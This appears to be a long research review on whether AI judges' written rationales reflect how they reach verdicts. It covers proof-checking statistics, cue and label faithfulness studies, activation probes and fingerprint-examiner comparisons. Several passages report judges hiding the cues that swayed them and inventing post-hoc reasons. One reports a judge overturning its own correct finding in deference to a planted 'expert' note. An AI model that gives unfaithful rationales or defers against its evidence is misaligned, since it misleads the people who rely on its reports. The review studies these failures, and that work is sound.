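When the reason for a rejection is wrong, the rejection is still right in 91 of 196.5 cases, or 46%. Half of all the proofs were invalid, so such a rejection tells us almost nothing about whether the proof is valid. The rejection shouldn't count as an acceptance, though, because only 25% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepts are invalid. It is sensible to treat the proof as unjudged.

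The 46% depends on the mix of proofs. If nine in ten were invalid, a GPT-5.5 rejection with a failed reason would be right 89% of the time, and if only one in ten were, 9% of the time. Both figures are close to the share of invalid proofs in the mix. The likelihood ratio of 0.86 is more useful than the 46% because a developer can combine it with whatever mix they expect.

### How much the assumptions matter

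The assumption that every mistaken rejection has a bad reason is fairly safe here, because proofs counted as valid only if the experts found no errors in them, not even small repairable ones. A judge might still complain truthfully that a valid proof skips a routine step, but that doesn't justify rejecting it. If the checker accepted such complaints as good reasons in a fifth of the mistaken rejections, a rejection whose reason failed the check would be right 52% of the time instead of 46%, and one whose reason passed would be right 93% of the time instead of always.

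Reading the 55.1% as a share of proofs is less safe, because the figure is an average of partial credits. The benchmark gives a correct rejection 1 point if it finds all the relevant errors without raising material false ones, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false ones, and 0.5 if it matches the experts' notes poorly. A wrong verdict earns nothing. GPT-5.5 could therefore have lost the 18.2 points in different ways.

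At one extreme, 36.4% of the invalid proofs got a rejection that scored 0.5, and all the other rejections were perfect. At the other extreme, almost every rejection scored 0.75, and none gave a reason that missed the fatal error. The example uses the midpoint, 18.2%. The failure rates of 8% to 25% calculated earlier from these scores are uncertain for the same reason, and the true rates could be up to twice as high, or close to zero.

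The next table repeats the calculation for two other judges. Its last column uses the highest failure rate the scores allow, which is the most favorable case for a rejection with a bad reason.

| Judge | All rejections: share that are right | Reason failed: share that are right | Reason failed, most favorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 46% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 45% | 62% |
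| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 30% | 46% |

Even in the most favorable case, a failed reason lowers the chance that the rejection is right by at least 14 percentage points for each judge. So the chance does fall, but the size of the drop is uncertain, especially for Claude Opus 4.8, which wrongly rejected only about 16 valid proofs.

A bad reason should also lower trust the most when the judge is Claude Opus 4.8. When it is right to reject a proof, it nearly always gives a good reason, so a bad one strongly suggests a mistake. A bad reason is weaker evidence of a mistake when the judge often reaches right verdicts for bad reasons. Elasky and colleagues describe a weak Qwen judge like this. Reviewers called between 30% and 75% of its correct rejections "lucky", meaning that the judge hadn't done the work that would justify them. If those rejections also had bad reasons, discovering a bad reason would multiply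 the odds that a rejection was right by 0.3 to 0.75, compared with about 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8. However, the weaker judge's rejections probably deserved less trust to start with.

### When only some of the reasons fail

Most rationales contain several reasons, and the effect of a wrong one depends on whether they are separate arguments or steps in the same argument. Under Pollock's rules, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it, and an argument is undefeated only if every inference in it is undefeated.

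Judges often give several separate arguments for a rejection. One fatal flaw is enough to invalidate a proof, so if a judge lists three and two don't exist, the third still justifies the rejection. Similarly, under the proof scoring, a judge that finds the first fatal error can receive 0.75 even if it also raises a few minor false objections.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that US rules bar from public housing both because its assets are above the limit and because it owns a suitable home. Asked to explain the denial, Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit, it would be denied again because of the home. For the same reason, the denial would still be correct if someone had miscounted the assets.

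Arunkumar V worked through every combination of facts in seven sets of rules, covering benefits and computer access. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons would have stood if any one reason were removed. Every combination counts equally in these figures, so they don't show how often this happens to real applicants.

The seventh set of rules, which controls access to software projects, was the exception. All its reasons for a denial involved the same fact about the user's role, so changing that fact could reverse the decision. An AI judge's objections can overlap in the same way. If it makes three complaints about a proof that all rest on one misread definition, correcting that misreading removes all three. A reader should check that the surviving reasons are separate before counting them.

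Wrong reasons are also some evidence about the reasons nobody has checked yet. The programmer knows that two of the three faults the judge reported are imaginary. Suppose the programmer knows nothing else about the judge and considers every possible rate of real faults equally likely. The rule of succession, a standard result, then gives the third fault a one in four chance of being real. If the programmer had also checked ten faults the judge reported earlier and found eight real, the chance would be 64%. Both estimates treat the faults as equally likely to be real, but a judge may well list its strongest one first. Checking the third fault is usually better than estimating.

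An acceptance is different because accepting a proof means that every step holds, so a faulty check leaves a gap that the judge's other checks can't fill. Elasky and colleagues found many such gaps on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and run it on the proposer's worked examples without checking it against the new grid. The checks on the worked examples could all have been correct, but the judge also needed to check the new grid.

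A proof can be correct even if the judge's reasons for accepting it have a gap. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and after the judge's checks each step has a 5% chance of hiding an error, independently of the others. The probability that the whole proof is sound is then 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If one check is worthless and the step it covered has a 20% chance of being wrong, the probability falls to about 50%. It falls further if the bad check shows that the judge was skimming, since the other nine checks are then suspect too.

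Under Pollock's weakest-link principle, by contrast, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference, so ten steps at 95% would leave the conclusion at 95%. Multiplying the percentages seems the better guide for finding errors in long proofs, because each extra step is another place for a mistake.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, treat accepting and rejecting a proof differently. They have a model verify the same proof several times in parallel and reject it if any run reports an error. This catches more errors, and they identify failure to catch errors as the main weakness of AI verifiers. But one invented error is also enough to get a valid proof rejected, so whether a reported error is real matters more than it would under a majority vote.

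### When the check is unreliable

So far, whoever checks the judge's reasons has made no mistakes. Real checkers do, and their mistakes weaken the conclusion that anyone can draw from a failed reason. Let *m* be the share of the judge's correct rejections that have a bad reason. Let *h* be the share of bad reasons that the checker catches, and *f* the share of good reasons that it wrongly faults. If all mistaken rejections have bad reasons, a report that the reason is bad multiplies the odds by

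$$m+(1-m)\frac{f}{h}$$

If the checker is perfect, *f* is 0 and the odds shrink by the full factor *m*. If it faults good and bad reasons equally often, the expression equals 1 and its report does not change the odds. The table applies this to GPT-5.5's rejections, using invented checkers and again assuming equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs.

| Bad reasons caught | Good reasons wrongly faulted | Rejection is right if the checker faults the reason | Rejection is right if the checker passes it |
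|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 54% | 96% |
| 60% | 30% | 68% | 84% |
| 15% | 15% | 78% | 78% |

A checker that is right most of the time, as in the third row, lowers the estimate only from 78% to 68% when it faults a reason. A developer who threw out every rejection whose reason this checker faulted would discard verdicts that are right about two times out of three.

The formula also assumes that the checker is equally accurate whether the judge's verdict is right or wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this when the checkers are people. Participants read a model's reasoning about moral questions and reported errors in it. They reported more errors when the model's verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard, even in reasoning that contained none. Some of them may have taken their disagreement with the verdict as a sign that the reasoning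 was faulty. A complaint from such a checker partly reflects their opinion of the verdict, so anyone who also asks for that opinion will count it twice.

An AI checker has a different weakness: a fluent rationale may persuade it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation attached, compared with 10% for an empty explanation that gave no support. These explanations defended answers rather than verdicts, so the effect on a model that checks rationales may differ. If it carries over, such a checker would miss many bad reasons, and its approval would be weaker evidence that a reason is sound.

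The question the checker is asked also matters. In Arunkumar V's experiments, AI judges asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct passed nearly all of them. This did not help identify the explanations that would leave an applicant denied again, since those could be true. A strong judge did identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Likewise, when a rejection states several faults, the checker needs to say both whether each fault is real and whether the rejection would stand without it.

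### Why a coherent rationale proves little

The results of Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that a coherent rationale is almost no evidence that the verdict is right. Annotators working from the rationales alone recovered 87% of the judges' wrong verdicts, as described earlier, and 85% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, so a coherent rationale should not change a reader's trust in the verdict.

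The test covered 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Where two annotators read the same rationale, they agreed 92% of the time, and annotators recovered the right preference from 99% of a control set written by people, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the high figure for wrong verdicts. In a larger automated analysis, the researchers deleted every sentence that expressed a preference, such as "B is better". The remaining text still pointed to the judge's own wrong verdict 59.0% of the time and to the human verdict 22.5% of the time.

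An automated check can make coherence look like a better sign of a correct verdict than it is. On the same 390 rationales, a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another recovered 79.1% of the right verdicts and 70.1% of the wrong ones. The annotators found no such gap, and they agreed with the model on only 72% of the rationales, so much of the difference probably came from the model's errors.

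Comparing the judge's reasons with a person's was more informative. The same kind of model scored how far each judge's rationale covered the points that the human annotator had made, and how far it contradicted them. The scores are average probabilities on a 100-point scale:

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human points covered, all criteria in one call | 35.9 | 21.0 |
| Human points covered, one criterion per call | 38.9 | 23.1 |
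| Contradiction, all criteria in one call | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Contradiction, one criterion per call | 6.9 | 9.7 |

Part of this gap is unavoidable because when the person prefers A and the judge prefers B, their reasons support different responses and will overlap less. The researchers also didn't test these scores against human ratings. Computing the scores requires a human rationale for the same pair, which usually comes with a human verdict. Someone who has that verdict can compare it with the judge's directly, so the scores are more useful for studying judges than for deciding whether to trust one.

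In the same study, asking for reasons had small and mixed effects on the verdicts. When the judge handled each criterion separately, agreement with people fell in 26 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The largest loss, 4.6 points, was on truthfulness, the criterion where a judge most needs to check facts. Naturalness and overall quality hardly changed.

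## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Checking a judge's stated reasons is most informative about its verdict if those reasons led to the verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they probably didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a synthetic loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one with the explanation that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

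Both explanations were coherent and cited a real figure, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence about religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason. The 3.7-point difference is small, though, and almost any change of wording can change the decision in a borderline case, so nobody can be sure that religion decided this particular application.

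### Reasons that come after the decision

Even when a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, it may already have settled on an answer before it finishes writing them.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied whether the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B produced their answers to multiple-choice questions. They used probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. On hard questions that need several steps, the reasoning looked genuine. When the models backtracked in writing, the probes nearly always showed a large internal shift somewhere in the same response.

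If AI judges work the same way, they are most likely to settle on a verdict before writing the rationale when the output is easy to judge. That wouldn't make the verdicts worse, since stopping the models early on the easy questions cut the text they generated by up to 80% with similar accuracy. But readers would learn little from the rationale about how the judge reached its verdict.

### Adding a cue that shouldn't matter

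Outsiders usually can't see a judge's activations, so most researchers test faithfulness using only its inputs and outputs. They record a verdict, add a cue that has no bearing on quality, and ask the judge again. If the verdict moves towards the cue and the rationale never mentions the cue, it has left out something that affected the verdict.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) summarizes the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answer was always the same letter. The models changed their answers but rarely mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. That same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and reported that DeepSeek-R1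 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where it had followed one.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the test to six judges. Each compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories. The researchers added a label after each text giving an invented fact about it, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of verdicts for the first text, and how many rationales mentioned the label.

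| Judge | Texts | Label | Change in verdicts | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |
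| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 0 points | 25% |

Averaged over all judges and labels, the change was about 18 points on factual answers, where 10% of rationales mentioned the label, and about 23 points on stories, where 2% did. The changes and percentages aren't directly comparable, because the percentages cover all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. The last two rows also show that a judge can mention a label that hardly changes its verdicts, so a mention is poor evidence that the label influenced the verdict.

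These are old models, but newer judges don't seem much steadier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests and measured how many more verdicts changed than chance would produce. The excess was 14.0 per 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and a median of 9.7 across five judges from 2026.

Giving the judge tools to check the facts doesn't solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers took the majority verdict of three ordinary runs, then did three more with a note in the prompt claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts,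 depending on the judge and the task. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and then failed the agent in deference to the expert. According to a panel of three models, the judge similarly stated the right conclusion and then overrode it in 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating too early. Opus 4.7 was one of the panel's three models and broke ties, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

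Deferring to an expert can help. When Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong and the note was right, the judge switched to the correct verdict 30% of the time. Telling it to distrust earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The judge's mistake was giving so much weight to a note that its own evidence contradicted.

A judge with tools also receives cues from outside its instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, though the models were giving opinions, not judging. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and included a cue to the user's political leaning. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as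 emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning, and it came in the user's message or through a tool.

The researchers took the answers that matched the user's leaning and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor them. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool than through the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also measured the share of all answers that matched the user's leaning without recording such a decision. This share was higher for tool cues in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. However, only 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's leaning, and some of those may have matched without any tailoring for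 the model to record.

### Labels, placebos and locked evidence

*Faithful or Fabricated?* is the most detailed cue study of judges, although its five judges are small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was rarely a real difference between them. Two people each reviewed 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

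The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** one summary carries the label "LLM" and the other the label of a traditional summarizing program. With paraphrased pairs the second label is false despite the condition's name.
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry official-looking badges with no information in them.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and answers again.

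A judge that went by the text alone would give the same verdict throughout. The next table shows how often each judge preferred the first candidate, which was labeled "LLM" in the true condition, and how often it changed its verdict after the reveal. All columns except the last show results with an ordinary prompt.

| Judge | Blind | True labels | Placebo | Changed after reveal | Changed after reveal, evidence locked |
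|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 96% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 92% | 82% | 15% |

Labels, and even empty badges, turned a nearly even split into a strong preference. The flipped condition is harder to interpret because the paper's two accounts of it conflict. The main text reports that judges with the ordinary prompt hardly followed the false labels, but the appendix reports that they kept favoring the side the labels indicated. The high rate of changed verdicts fits the appendix better, since a judge that ignored the false labels would have little reason to change its verdict on seeing the true ones. But the paper reports no control in which the judge was asked again without new labels, and small models may change their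 answers just because they are asked again.

The study also compared explanations in cases where the labels had left the verdict unchanged. It converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the two lists, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81, which the paper interprets as substantial rewriting. But by the paper's own formula, unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so these values would mean that the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings, which is hard to believe when both explain the same verdict on the same summaries. In another of the paper's tests, which padded one summary with redundant text, the distance for ordinary judges was only 0.14 to 0.18. The explanations probably did change a lot, but the 0.75 to 0.81 shouldn't be taken literally.

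The rewritten explanations didn't clearly move towards the labels either, so an explanation can change a great deal without repeating the stereotype that the label suggests. The researchers checked whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favored label or of the other label. It was closer to the favored label's description about 43% of the time for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three models.

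The paper's remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, is the procedure mentioned earlier, in which the judge records evidence in locked notes before scoring. The notes cover accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the scores determine the verdict. Forensic laboratories use a similar order for human examiners. With the lock, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal, compared with 76% to 85% without it.

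Just telling the judges to use the four criteria made little difference, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. In the padding test it made the judges worse. Their verdicts moved towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for ordinary judges and at most 2 with the lock. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the criteria prompt printed in the paper asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the lock's benefit may come largely from writing the evidence first.

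Much of the improvement also comes from ties. With the lock, judges called 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons a tie, but they never did so with the ordinary prompt, even though it allowed ties. Ties were usually the right answer here, and a judge that keeps answering "tie" has few verdicts to change. Developers also need to know whether a locked judge still notices when one summary is better, and this can't be tested on near-identical pairs. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so they could affect which passages it quotes. Hiding the labels, where possible, is simpler than using the lock.

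The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The differences in the table are too large for chance to explain, but they may not carry over to stronger judges or to tasks such as checking proofs.

### Scores and comments that don't explain the verdict

Judges that work from a rubric offer another way to test their reasons, because their scores on the separate criteria should account for the overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The simplest version of the test fits the equation

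$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

where *o*<sub>i</sub> is the overall verdict on comparison *i*, *f*<sub>ij</sub> is the score on criterion *j*, and each β<sub>j</sub> is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts. The last term, ε<sub>i</sub>, is whatever the scores leave unexplained. A second version also allows for curves and for interactions between criteria.

The scores left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 45% of the variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores predicted very little about its verdicts, leaving 71% of the variation unexplained with its reasoning mode on and 87% to 90% with it off.

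The unexplained 90% of the verdict didn't necessarily come from hidden motives. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the request, so correctness could count for more in a coding question than in a poem. The equation uses the same weights for every request, so it treats any such adjustment as unexplained. Even when the scores explain a verdict well, they may not have produced it. In most settings, scores on the different criteria were almost perfectly correlated, as they would be if a judge formed a general impression and then filled in every score to match.

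Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested whether a language model's review comments follow a score supplied in the prompt. Specialists had scored 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. Language models reviewed each paper, sometimes with a suggested score. When the suggestion was the specialists' score, Llama-3.1-405B matched it for 84% of papers, up from 64% without a suggestion.

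The models didn't simply copy the suggested scores. When they saw each paper with every suggested score from 1 to 4 in turn, their final score matched the suggestion 32% of the time. A reviewer that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would match 25% of the time. The correlation between suggested and final scores was only 0.32.

When the right suggestion corrected a score, the comments tended to change too. In the main analysis, which used Llama-3.1-8B, reviews whose scores had been too low became noticeably more positive if the suggestion fixed the score and hardly changed if it didn't. But among reviews whose scores had been too high, those with corrected scores covered about 24% of the specialists' reasons for marking the paper down, compared with 20% for those with uncorrected scores, across the settings tested. The suggestion brought the scores into line with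 the specialists' but added few of their reasons, so a correct score was hardly any evidence that the model had found the same weaknesses.

### What the verdict leaves out

A judge's internal activations may also contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 64 open-weight judges. The clearest results come from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human preference only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, even with results averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on human preferences and given only the judges' activations predicted the preference correctly 84.6% of the time.

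A probe could do well by learning that shorter answers usually win, since always picking the shorter one would score 79.9%. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training it. The probe still got 68.6% right, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled preferences. So the activations contained information about quality that was not reflected in the verdicts, though much less than one would infer from the 84.6% figure.

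The probe's advantage was smaller elsewhere. Across eight benchmarks, the probe averaged 72% and the verdicts averaged 63%. The advantage largely disappeared on benchmarks where length was a weak predictor of which answer people preferred, and the probe had no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

A probe can read information about the right answer from inside a judge, and changing the judge's activations can change its verdict, as Mukherjee and Sitaram showed in 41 judges. They distinguish these findings from the claim that the judge used this particular information when it decided, which they didn't show. A probe uses human labels that the judge never had, so it may pick out a pattern that played no part in the judge's decision. The findings therefore don't establish that the judge knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. Still, the experiments suggest a test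 that doesn't depend on the judge's own account. Researchers could find internal components that carry a preference for longer answers and switch them off. If that reversed a verdict whose rationale praised only the winner's accuracy, the rationale would have left out the judge's preference for length.

### Does leaving out a cue make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A few sentences can't list everything that affected a large network's output. A hint might lead a model to construct an argument that then leads it to the answer. In that case, the stated reasons would have contributed to the answer even though the text never mentioned the hint.

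The experiments mainly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. Under the usual test, at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful, because the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis and asked the model to answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning had affected the answer. A further analysis found that hints could influence answers through reasoning that didn't mention them.

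The argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. With 16 explanations per question, one small Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time. But if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. Someone deciding whether to trust a verdict usually has a single explanation, which would probably leave the professor out. For two less conspicuous hints, generating more explanations hardly increased the chance of a mention.

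The main objection still holds, since leaving a cue out of the stated reasons doesn't prove that those reasons played no part in the verdict. In the loan example, the applicant's debt may have contributed to both decisions, although it can't explain why they differed. The reply is weaker for judges that write the verdict first, as those in Marioriyad and colleagues' study did, because their written reasons can't have passed on a cue's influence to a verdict they had already given.

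It is also hard to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young had three classifiers label the same reasoning from 10,276 cases in which one of twelve open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for set phrases and found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. The second added a panel of language models to check the cases that the search missed, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and found an acknowledgment in only 69.7%.

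The gap was much wider for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The search and panel together counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. A model might write that "the professor suggested B" and then argue for B on other grounds, mentioning the hint without saying that it influenced the answer. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study, although the questions and prompts were different.

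A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. When Gema and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second classifier, the rates rose for every model, but the main findings stayed the same. Rates also depend on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied Young's cases, found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their working and in their final answers. A developer who keeps only a judge's final rationale shouldn't assume that a rate measured on the full working applies to that rationale.

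### What this means for a reason that someone has checked

A false reason is weaker evidence against a verdict if the reason had no part in producing it. Take a judge whose rejections are right 78% of the time, and assume that its mistaken rejections always come with false reasons. If its stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdicts, and it names a real fault in 95% of its correct rejections, then finding that a stated fault doesn't exist lowers the chance that the rejection is right to about 15%. If it instead makes up its reasons after reaching a verdict, and names a real fault in only half of its correct rejections, the same finding lowers the chance only to about 64%. The 78% comes from the earlier example with GPT-5.5, and the rest is for illustration.

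Once someone has measured how often a judge's correct rejections come with bad reasons, that rate needs no further allowance for unfaithfulness, because it already includes the cases where the judge decided on other grounds. The allowance matters when nobody has measured the rate for this judge, and a reader has to guess it or use the rate for a judge whose explanations are more faithful.

Even a true reason can be weaker evidence of sound judgment if it didn't produce the verdict, especially in comparisons, where both outputs usually have strengths and weaknesses. In the Tips example, the experts criticized response A for never naming the product and response B for dropping the "play in advance" idea. A judge that prefers whichever response comes first could give a true reason for either choice, so a true reason would be little evidence that it had weighed the two responses properly.

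By contrast, if a judge finds a fatal error in a proof and the error is real, the proof is invalid, even if the judge rejected the proof because of a label and only found the error while looking for something to write. The reader can rely on the error itself instead of trusting the judge. Similarly, for the judge that confirmed all 200 rows and then deferred to the supposed expert, what it found in the database is better evidence than its verdict.

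## What studies of forensic examiners show

Fingerprint examiners, like AI judges, give a verdict and record the features that support it. Researchers have tested these examiners for about twenty years, often with prints from known fingers, so there is good evidence about both their verdicts and their reasons.

An examiner compares a print from a crime scene, which is often smudged or incomplete, with a known print from a suspect or a police database. Examiners rely mainly on minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2011), in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, describes the four steps that FBI examiners follow:

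1. Analysis: the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and decides whether it has enough reliable detail to be worth comparing.
2. Comparison: the examiner puts the two prints side by side and looks for features that agree or differ.
3. Evaluation: the examiner declares an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result.
4. Verification: a second examiner repeats the first three steps. The FBI requires this for every identification, but not for the other verdicts.

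The marked minutiae are the examiner's rationale. A mark is a valid reason if the ridge really ends or splits there and the known print has a matching feature.

### How accurate the verdicts are

A black-box study tests whether examiners reach the right verdict, without examining how they reach it. The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, ran the first large one, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). The 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made this mistake at least once.

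The newest repeat is *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), with 156 examiners. Each received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. Nobody told them the proportions, according to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. These were their verdicts:

| Verdict | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
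|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Crime-scene print not worth comparing | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One examiner made most of the false identifications, so the 0.2% depends heavily on who took part. The 4.2% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7.5%, which leaves out prints that examiners considered not worth comparing. Leaving them out here too would raise the 4.2% to about 5%. Participants in both studies knew they were taking a test, so their error rates in casework may differ.

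Even so, the table implies that an identification is about 300 times as likely when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. The corresponding ratio for GPT-5.5's rejections of proofs was about 3.5. This difference affects how much a bad reason matters. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, and discovering a bad reason cuts the odds that the verdict is right by a factor of ten. The examiner's identification would still be right about 97% of the time, but GPT-5.5's rejection only about 26% of the time.

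### Different examiners mark different features

Black-box studies don't record examiners' reasons, so the same research group ran a "white box" study, *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014). The 170 examiners each received 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320 and marked the features they used.

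When both prints came from the same finger, the number of matching minutiae an examiner marked predicted that examiner's own verdict very well, but predicted other examiners' verdicts less well. Predicting an identification whenever the count was eight or more was wrong 6.0% of the time for the same examiner's verdict. Using one examiner's count to predict another's verdict was wrong 20.4% of the time. An examiner who marked ten matching minutiae had about a 90% chance of declaring an identification, while a different examiner's chance reached 90% only when the first had marked 17.

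Examiners also disagreed about which minutiae were there. In *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016), about 12 people marked each crime-scene print. Half of the sets of marks that examiners made before seeing the known print included at least one minutia that nobody else had marked. Such minutiae made up 16.8% of those marked in blurred areas, compared with 6.6% in clear ones.

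Some of this variation is probably harmless. Two examiners can rely on different but real minutiae, and some may have seen the same features but recorded them differently, since many were new to the software. The researchers had also chosen pairs on which they expected disagreement. The examiners still rarely made the most serious mistake, a false identification, which occurred once in 582 comparisons of prints from different fingers. So a verdict can be reliable even when a second expert would give different reasons for it.

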